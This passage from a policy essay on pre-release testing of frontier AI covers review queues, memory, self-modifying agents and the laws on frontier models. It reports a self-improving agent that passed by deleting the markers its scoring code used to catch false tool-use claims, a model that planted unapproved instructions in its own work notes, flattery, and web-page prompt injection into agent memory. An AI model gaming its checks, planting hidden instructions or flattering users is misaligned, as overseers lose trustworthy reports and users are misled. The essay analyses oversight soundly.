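before its review starts. The tenth model arrives on day 189, but the team is busy until day 270, so it waits 81 days. Its review ends 111 days after it arrived. By one estimate, open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by just over four months, so by the time the tenth model went on sale, anyone might soon be able to download something comparable.

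A deadline would remove the queue but shorten the tests. If the team had to finish each review within 30 days of a model's arrival, it would have only 21 days for every model after the first, enough for 70% of the work the regulator considered necessary. If a model could also go on sale automatically when time ran out, as drugs once could, the regulator would be strongly tempted to let doubtful ones through.

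If releases were evenly spaced, two teams would each get a new model every 42 days and have 12 days to spare, but releases come in bunches. Judging roughly by system card dates, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have occupied one team from 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the other from 3 September. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, reviewed together, would have arrived on 22 September and waited nine days for a team, and OpenAI's always-on agents would have waited four. Google and xAI would have needed a third team.

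The regulator could save time by fully reviewing only models that go beyond the developer's earlier ones. At most two of the summer's five Anthropic cards, released 84 days apart, would have needed full review. If all five companies with CAISI agreements released such models at that rate, one would arrive about every 17 days, which is still too often for a single team. Assessors inside the company could start before the model was finished, which would shorten the wait at the end but not reduce the total work.

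Hiring more people is the obvious answer, but it is difficult because most people who can do this work are employed by the companies they would be testing. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships that require graduates to work in public service, and rules to stop evaluators from using the role as a route to a job at a developer.

Governments could also have to wait for one another. US officials and Britain's AISI both tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. If the US insisted on testing first, and each government took 30 days, the company would wait 60 days or launch before AISI had finished. AISI already had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay, provided the developer could give both teams enough computing power and each government would let the other see an unreleased model.

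## Systems that keep changing after approval

Even with enough testers, a regulator can approve only the system that exists on the day of the test. All pre-release approval depends on people then using that same system. For a fixed snapshot of a model, a developer can come close to guaranteeing this by recording the configuration and publishing a fingerprint of the weights. But some products change in normal operation, without anyone deciding to release a new version.

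Some AI systems use continual learning, which means updating a model from new experience after deployment. Others are self-modifying systems, which change their own weights, code, instructions or tools. With a one-off update, the only legal question is whether the change is big enough to need a new test. If a system keeps changing, a regulator that insists on testing every change may never finish testing it.

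### A fixed model with a growing memory

ChatGPT and many AI agents keep notes from earlier sessions and read them later. In April 2025 OpenAI extended this feature so that ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations. The weights stay fixed, but after a year of use the model reads a lot of material that no tester saw.

Memory can affect how a model behaves. In explaining the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a user's saved memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread. The model that OpenAI held back in autumn 2026 inserted unapproved instructions into notes summarising its own work. A model that reads such a note in a later session may follow it, even if it behaved well when testers started it without notes. Attackers could also plant instructions in a web page, because an agent may save the text without recognising what it contains.

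Testers could give the model invented histories of different lengths, some containing hostile notes, and repeat the tests of its conduct, rather than wait a year for its memory to fill. AISI did something similar when it added facts to the summary that Mythos 5 was working from. No set of invented histories will cover everything that millions of users store, so a regulator might also approve rules for the memory itself, such as its maximum length and whether the agent may store instructions as well as facts. If something goes wrong, clearing the memory restores the system that the testers approved.

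### Retraining on users' reactions

A service that retrains its model every week on users' reactions has different weights by the second week, and some products update far more often. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor described how it trained its autocomplete model, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The training rewarded suggestions that programmers accepted and penalised those they rejected. The company released new versions several times a day, and needed about two hours to roll one out and collect the data for the next.

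Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. That is a real improvement, but these figures come from the same reactions that the training rewarded, so they can't reveal a fault that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Fast updates are fairly safe in autocomplete because the programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

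In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a method that lets a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on those notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. These answers serve as the check on each update, and reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of notes that lead to better answers.

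In the SEAL experiments, the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as the updates accumulated. A test of the latest passage alone would miss this. SEAL is still research, and the forgetting is one reason a company would hesitate to sell a model that trains itself this way.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine is an old idea for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

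The system began with one coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent studied records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. The new agent then attempted 10 tasks to show that it could still edit code. If it passed, it attempted 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the most promising agents went on to a total of 200 tasks. The system discarded any agent that no longer ran or could no longer edit code, and kept the rest, including some that scored worse than their parents.

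After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. It had given itself more precise editing tools and a procedure for attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. The researchers then put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both agents. The original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the rewritten one 59.5%, so changing the code around the same weights had tripled the score. An argument that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harmless because it failed difficult tasks in the original agent would no longer have held once an agent had rewritten its tools.

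The experiment also shows that repeatedly testing a system on the same tasks can exaggerate its progress. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller, probably because the best of many agents on 50 tasks owes part of its score to luck. A developer that checks every update against one small set of tests would have the same problem.

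Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, kept a record of every change, and did not deploy the agents. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour. But Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part, described an experiment in which the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect these claims, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers caught it because they could trace each change.

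In this system, people wrote the procedure that selected the agents, and the agents could not alter it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure by which they improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so no one has time to test a change before it is used.

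Systems that rewrite most of their own code are still at the research stage, but commercial coding agents already write scripts and instruction files that they reuse in later sessions. Whatever else these agents may change, they should probably not be able to change the tests and monitors used to check them. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

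### A model built largely by its predecessor

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write whole files. Claude now writes most of the company's internal code, so a new Claude model is already partly the work of older ones. But people still run the process, and no company has reported a model that designed and trained its successor alone.

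A successor built this way does not have to change after approval, because its developer can freeze the weights once training ends and test them like any other model's. But the predecessor may have written the code for the tests, or may be grading them, as Mythos 5 did for Mythos 5.1. It may also help the company produce new models faster than outsiders can examine them.

### Small losses and small risks

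If a rule allows each update to score up to one percentage point below the previous version, a service that initially passes 95% of its test tasks could pass only 75% after 20 weekly updates without any update breaking the rule.

Comparing each update with a fixed reference, such as the version the regulator approved, catches small losses that add up over many updates. If each update loses one point and the rule allows a total loss of three, the fourth update fails. The accumulated loss is also easier to detect than the loss from a single update. On 1,000 tasks, an ordinary significance test would detect a real fall from 95% to 94% only about one time in six, but it would almost never miss a fall to 75%.

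A fixed set of tests goes out of date. If a service reads tax forms, the correct answers change when the forms do, and an old test would count some right answers as wrong. The developer has to replace some of the tests from time to time, and should rerun the approved version on the new ones so that later versions can still be compared with it.

Rare faults add up in a different way. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of carrying a serious fault past the gate, and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is

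1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

To bring the chance of at least one fault getting through in a year down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the risk of each update to about 0.1%. This assumes that faults are independent. If the gate has one blind spot, the faults that get through will tend to cluster, which makes a year without any more likely but a bad year worse.

Updating less often helps only if the developer uses the extra time for better tests. Suppose one in ten weekly updates contains a serious fault and a quick check catches 90% of these faults, so 1% of updates are released with one. If the developer bundles 13 weeks of changes and runs the same quick check, about as many faults will get through over a year as with weekly updates. If three months of testing catches 99% of them, the chance that a serious fault gets through in a year falls to about 5%.

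### Freezing between checkpoints

The simplest answer is to stop the system from changing between tests. The developer can keep collecting feedback and training new versions, but customers use a frozen snapshot until the next one passes. A self-modifying agent can work under the same rule if it can propose changes to its code but not install them. Customers then use the same system that evaluators tested, as the approval process assumes, and the rule fits the dated snapshots that developers already sell.

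A freeze would make customers wait longer for improvements, including urgent ones. Anthropic put a new filter on Fable 5 to block a newly discovered jailbreak, and few people would have wanted that filter to wait for a quarterly checkpoint. A freeze therefore needs an emergency exception limited to changes that tighten the safeguards or restore an earlier version. The developer would still have to announce a tighter filter, because it can break a customer's work, as Fable's did.

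Freezing also removes most of the benefit of an agent that learns on the job. A company might not want to wait three months for its agent to remember how staff handle refunds. For such products, a regulator has to accept some change between tests and decide how to limit it.

### Approving the procedure instead of each update

The FDA already approves some changes to medical software in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a list of future changes along with the device, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

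The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes the three parts of a change control plan for devices that use AI.

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The manufacturer states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
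- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes pass marks set in advance. If a change fails for reasons that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

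The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original would catch the 20 lost points. The FDA also asks manufacturers that intend to reuse test data how they will keep their developers from learning too much about it. A similar problem inflated the Polyglot score. The law also guards against drift between products. A manufacturer may get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but if the older device has a plan, the comparison must normally use the version from before the plan's changes.

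One of the FDA's hypothetical examples concerns intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can install it and tell users about the change. In another version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan did not cover it.

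*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update that followed similar rules. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to reach the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The researchers also compared it with the previous version on subgroups of patients, and kept each patient's data from appearing in both the training and test sets.

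Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Only 72% of those plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for, including a way of notifying users. So the approach has a short record, mostly from devices whose makers chose to take part.

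A device updated under a plan must keep its intended use, and a manufacturer that wants to change the plan generally has to apply again. A device that departs from the plan may become illegal to sell. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests setting boundaries on them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model at will.

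These limits would make it hard to use a change-control plan for a general-purpose model. A device that detects one emergency has a known purpose, and doctors can usually establish the right answer, but nobody could list every use of ChatGPT and set a pass mark for each. General-purpose models also gain unexpected abilities much more often, so a frontier developer that followed the rule in the intensive care example would constantly be submitting new applications.

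A plan could work better for a narrow product built on a general model, such as an invoice reader, or for narrow kinds of change. For example, a developer might get advance approval to adjust a model's tone by training it on user ratings, as long as its scores for flattery, refusals and dangerous abilities stayed within set limits. A new training run would still need a full evaluation.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. It requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, except for changes the provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A vague definition could let a provider make almost any change without a new assessment.

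### Limits, monitoring and going back

Both a freeze and a plan need rules for when a model must be evaluated again. The rules should cover gains in dangerous abilities as well as losses in quality. If a weekly retraining raised a model's hacking score by ten points, a regulator would want to see it, even though customers might be happy with the new version. The rules should also require a new evaluation after a set time, since the tests that trigger one may miss changes in things they do not measure.

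| System | What a regulator could approve | What should trigger a new evaluation | How to undo a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model with growing memory | The model and the rules for its memory | A larger memory, or notes shared between users | Clear the memory |
| Service retrained every week | The retraining procedure and its pass marks | A score too far from the approved version's, in either direction | Restore the last good snapshot |
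| Agent that rewrites its code | The sandbox, the tests and the parts it cannot change | New tools or permissions | Restore the old code and repair outside damage |
| Successor built largely by AI | The successor itself | Every new frontier model | Return to the older model |

Monitoring shortens the time a fault lasts. If each weekly update has a 1% risk of introducing a serious fault, the developer should expect about one every two years. If monitors find each fault in two days, users are exposed for about one day a year on average. If nobody notices for 45 days, the average rises to more than three weeks a year. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to a previous version, and a frontier developer could be required to state such criteria before launch.

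Restoring an old snapshot is easy only if the developer has kept it running, and restoring it may not fix the problem. If the fault came from the training data, retraining on the same data will bring it back. A bad version may also have written notes into users' stored memories, which the restored model will read. A rollback also cannot recover a file that an agent has deleted or retract data that it has published. This is a reason to control a system that only drafts text less strictly than one that can act on other people's computers.

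### Whether people can keep up

All of these answers rely on people having time to look at the results. If AI speeds up AI development, a review designed for today's pace may soon be too slow.

The best evidence about the pace of improvement comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The assessment was separate from the work of the assessors now embedded in the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

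METR hedged both estimates heavily. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes it as writing that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.) The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

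Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Earlier, in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that this implied a researcher's output had more than doubled, if a line of code was worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

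Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued that the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, but the removal means that the public has to trust METR's judgment about how fast AI development is moving, which a gate would have to keep up with.

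Faster progress shortens safety margins. Suppose testers find that a model is about six months away from a dangerous ability at the old pace of progress. At twice that pace the margin is three months, and at three times the pace it is two. Anthropic wants developers to publish a risk report every six months. At 1.9 times the old pace, each report would cover what used to be more than 11 months of progress.

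Independent reviews already lag behind new models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. By the time METR published the review on 8 May, Anthropic had given its partners a newer model, Mythos Preview. The same thing probably happened in the autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so METR's 11-week assessment would have overlapped with at least one of them.

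Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, replied to METR in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor on its own. Weak recursion is common in history, as when ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion has never happened, as far as anyone knows, and Ball finds almost no evidence of it in METR's report.

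Ball's argument depends on the phrase "well-specified tasks". Someone has to specify those tasks, and Ball suspects that researchers usually do, following objectives set by managers. METR's findings partly support this, because Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom contributed autonomously. But METR also saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Ball adds that the company's use of computing power to run models, rather than train them, has grown enormously, so higher spending explains part of the speed-up.

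If Ball is right, people still make the decisions that a gate would need to examine, such as what to train a model for and whether to give it to staff, so human review has not already become impossible. The worry about time largely remains, because Ball accepts that weak recursion could produce faster progress over the next year than anyone has yet seen and significantly raise the risks. A six-month margin shrinks at the same rate under either kind of recursion.

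Ball opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because developers rely on it for safety research and monitoring. But Ball supports requiring the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits. These measures suit a fast-moving developer better than a review that starts when the model is finished. Ball also wants people to keep control over AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

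thezvi reads the same evidence with much more alarm, and thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that improvement on tests with checkable answers will carry over to research as a whole. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build the software but were poor at choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had failed. This is a good reason to doubt that the models tested could run a research programme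 alone, but it doesn't undermine METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic chose the hypotheses and AI helped them work faster.

Salvaggio also quotes a technical paper's remark that every improvement loop assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment". This suggests that regulators should focus scarce human time on the signal used to select updates. People cannot read every line of code or every weekly update, but they can examine the signal, which changes much less often than the models. They might ask whether it rewards flattery, whether the system can tamper with it, and what it fails to measure.

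If a developer must wait for evaluation results before releasing a model, its released models can't get ahead of the review. Development can still outpace review in models the developer keeps for internal use, and the developer may lose ground to rivals the rule doesn't cover. The objection that AI develops too fast for human evaluation therefore applies mainly to internal models and the disadvantages of waiting. It would become much stronger if AI systems also chose the research goals, designed the tests and interpreted the results, because a person could still sign the approval but would have little independent basis for it.

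### Whether customers would slow the changes down

Business customers might prevent much of this by refusing to buy systems that keep changing. Many already find it costly to replace a model in a finished application. A supplier that changed the weights of the model in a bank's payment system every week would probably lose the bank as a customer.

About 95% of the AI medical devices studied by Patryk Dabek and colleagues had no plan for changes, but this figure can't show whether hospitals prefer software that stays the same. The researchers called the low use of plans a missed opportunity and suspected that unidentified barriers were discouraging manufacturers.

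How much stability customers want depends on how they use the output. A programmer who sees every suggestion from an autocomplete tool can tolerate several new versions a day, because a bad suggestion takes only a second to dismiss. A company that processes invoices overnight discovers a bad update only when errors appear in its accounts. Businesses may also welcome changes they control, such as an agent's growing memory of how they handle refunds.

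A developer can satisfy these customers without slowing down by selling the bank a frozen snapshot while it updates the consumer app every week and keeps improving its internal models. The snapshot will eventually reach its retirement date, and faster development would give the developer more reason to bring that date forward.

Customers' preferences would also do little to protect anyone else. A business that uses a model to read invoices will test each update on invoices, and it has no reason to refuse an update because the model has also become better at breaking into hospital networks.

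## Should the law forbid untested releases?

Customers have little reason to reject a model because it could harm other people, so those people have to rely on the law for protection. No American or European law requires a model to pass a test before release. The closest laws, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, require large developers to assess a model's worst risks and write down what they find, but let the developer decide whether to release the model.

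### What the laws require now

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its release. A developer that earns more than $500 million a year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part outside evaluators played. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The act does not require a model to pass these assessments, so a company could publish alarming results and release the model at the same time.

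The act has more force where it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A company whose framework rules out releasing a model above a certain score would break the law by releasing one. But the company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently relax its rule, release the model and explain afterwards.

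New York came closer to a ban. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the rule. The rule also covered a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing and testing it, so it would have reached some of the internal deployment that worries METR.

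The state replaced the act before it took effect. The new text, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in January, drops the prohibition and applies from 1 January 2027. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not tests. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to file.

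Illinois's act is the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. At the rate Anthropic published system cards in the summer of 2026, a company would release about 15 sets of models between audits.

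The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code promise to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. They also send the EU's AI Office their reasons for that decision and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

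This is the closest of the four to a must-pass rule, but the company writes the standard and judges whether the model meets it. The AI Office gets the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still considers the chapter far stricter than ordinary industry practice. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes a separate power, held by the Commission since August 2026, to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can use this power after a release, but developers do not need its approval beforehand.

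China comes much closer to forbidding untested releases. Companies that offer chatbots to the public there must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, people must check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, so the test can't reveal much about rare dangers. The standard also covers political content, including anything that undermines state power.

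Congress has passed no comparable law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new chance to set rules when they take control next year, but that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### Harm to people who never chose the model

The main argument for a ban is that an untested model could harm people who don't use it, for example through a weapon or a power cut, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot. In May 2026 a group of conservative organisations and activists, including Stephen Bannon, asked Trump to require safety tests before frontier models go on sale. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that their letter listed threats to infrastructure, finance and biosecurity, and compared AI with nuclear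 material and aircraft.

Developers also gain from a release while bearing only part of the harm it may cause. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a developer $200 million in sales and remove a 1% chance of a $30 billion disaster. The tests are worth the wait because they prevent $300 million in expected damage. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves it only $30 million, which is less than the sales it would lose.

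Competition makes this worse. Suppose two developers face the same choice, and each would lose only $20 million if both waited, because their customers would have nowhere else to go. If one waits alone, the other takes $200 million of its business. The table shows what the first company gains or loses, in millions of dollars, including its $30 million share of the expected damage if it releases early.

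| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | −20 | −200 |
| Company releases now | +170 | −30 |

The company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and each loses $30 million, although each would have preferred that both wait. A rule that binds both would get them that result. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause alone, and Amodei wants a waiting period that applies to every leading developer.

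Real companies do not always behave like this. OpenAI held back a deceptive model in autumn 2026, perhaps because its customers would have disliked it too. Companies are probably most tempted to release early when the dangers are ones customers would never notice.

Some releases also can't be undone. A developer that waits a month unnecessarily can still release the model, but it can't recall published weights or reverse an attack. This is a reason to be more careful about open-weight models than about hosted ones. Waiting can also do permanent harm, though, if the model would have helped someone who was ill.

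### What the customers' argument supports

Harm to business customers is a much weaker argument for a ban. A new model does not harm a customer who can keep using the old one. The harm comes when the developer retires the old snapshot, changes the model behind a name or tightens a filter. A model that has passed every safety test can still break a customer's invoice software, so a ban on untested models would not solve the problem.

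Rules requiring developers to keep model snapshots available, give longer notice and announce changes would help more than a ban. Small firms can't negotiate these terms themselves, but the law usually addresses weak bargaining power by requiring fairer terms, as consumer law does with warranties, rather than forbidding the sale.

Customers also want different things. A single compulsory test would delay a marketing agency that wants a new model on release day, and would not satisfy a bank that needs to test the model on its own data.

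Both arguments apply when a customer's failure hurts other people. If thousands of hospitals and airlines use the same model, a bad update can affect all of them at once, as the CrowdStrike file did. Regulators already control some of these uses, such as medical devices, and can require tests for each use. For other uses, a staged release would limit the damage without a general ban on untested releases.

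### Delay, and the evidence from drugs

Mandatory evaluation delays good models along with bad ones, and the best evidence of the harm from such delays comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency aimed to decide on standard applications within 12 months, and later within 10. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. By these estimates, faster reviews saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as were lost to unsafe drugs.

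The estimate counts only against slow reviews, because the drugs had still been through clinical trials and the gain came from hiring more reviewers and giving them deadlines.

Wrong approvals can also do great harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Vioxx patients could find out what had harmed them, but people who die waiting for an unapproved drug rarely know that it would have saved them. A regulator therefore hears more about its wrong approvals than about its delays, which gives it a reason to be too slow.

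The same trade-off can be written down for AI. Let *q* be the chance that a model has a serious fault, *c* the share of such faults that the tests catch, *H* the harm a fault would do, *b* the daily benefit of having the new model, and *T* the delay in days. The gate is worth having if

*q* × *c* × *H* > *b* × *T*

If a new model is worth $10 million a day to its users, a 30-day delay costs $300 million. If tests catch half of serious faults, and such a fault would do $10 billion of harm, the gate pays for itself when more than 6% of models have one. If the harm is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.6%. Nobody knows the share of models with a serious fault (*q*) or the harm it would do (*H*) with any confidence, but by this formula a gate makes more sense for dangers that could be very large than for ordinary faults.

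The daily benefit is also smaller than it looks, because users keep the old model while they wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes this point in *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argues that if someone in 2020 had offered you a much lower risk of catastrophe in return for always using models three months behind the best, you would have accepted, since you would get the same future three months later. The argument is weaker if people are dying of something the new model could help cure, or if attackers have a better model than defenders.

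Urgent security fixes need separate treatment, and the European code handles them fairly well. It requires a company to finish a full new assessment before changing a model only if the change seriously undermines the company's earlier reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. A tighter filter would not normally do that, so the company could install it at once.

A deadline limits the delay but may let some models through unreviewed if the agency is understaffed. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Deadlines may also lower the quality of reviews. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those approved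 close to a deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems.

### Large companies and small ones

A compulsory test costs a small company roughly as much as a large one. If the test costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, and a company with $100 million spends 5%. The small company may also have to wait longer for an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors in Illinois at first, and the largest developers can book them early.

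The law can reduce the burden on smaller companies. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application that includes clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first drug. California, New York and Illinois apply the heaviest duties in their AI laws only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product on sale yet could build a very capable model and escape most of the duties. New York's original act would have covered it, because that version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. But a threshold based on computing power can become too broad. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25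 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

A threshold based on what a model can do would be better, with a cheap screening test for every large model and expensive tests only for those that score high. The screening could still be a nuisance for a small company, but the state could run it or pay for it. Anthropic and other leading developers have proposed rules, so the details should be checked for provisions that favor them, but that isn't much of a reason to reject the rules, since those companies would bear most of the costs.

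### A power that officials could misuse

A government that can block a release can also threaten to block one. Chinese reviewers check political content as well as safety, and an American administration could be tempted to do the same. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met certain standards of political neutrality. That order covered only the government's own purchases, but an agency that could block any release would have far more influence over the political content of models.

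Supporters can reply that the government already has this power in a worse form, as the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed. A statute could list the permitted grounds, exclude political opinions, require written reasons and send disputes to a judge.

This reply is partly right, but a legal approval requirement would bring officials and developers together at every major launch, not once in an emergency. A company that needs approval every few weeks may concede small matters to avoid trouble on large ones, and no court would review those concessions. Publishing the pass marks in advance would help, because an official who delayed a model that had passed would have to explain why.

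### Foreign and open models

An American rule could cover any model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based. It couldn't stop people from downloading weights from a foreign website, so it would mostly delay public access to new capabilities by about four months, which is how far open models trail closed ones. That delay could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair the software flaws that the new model could find.

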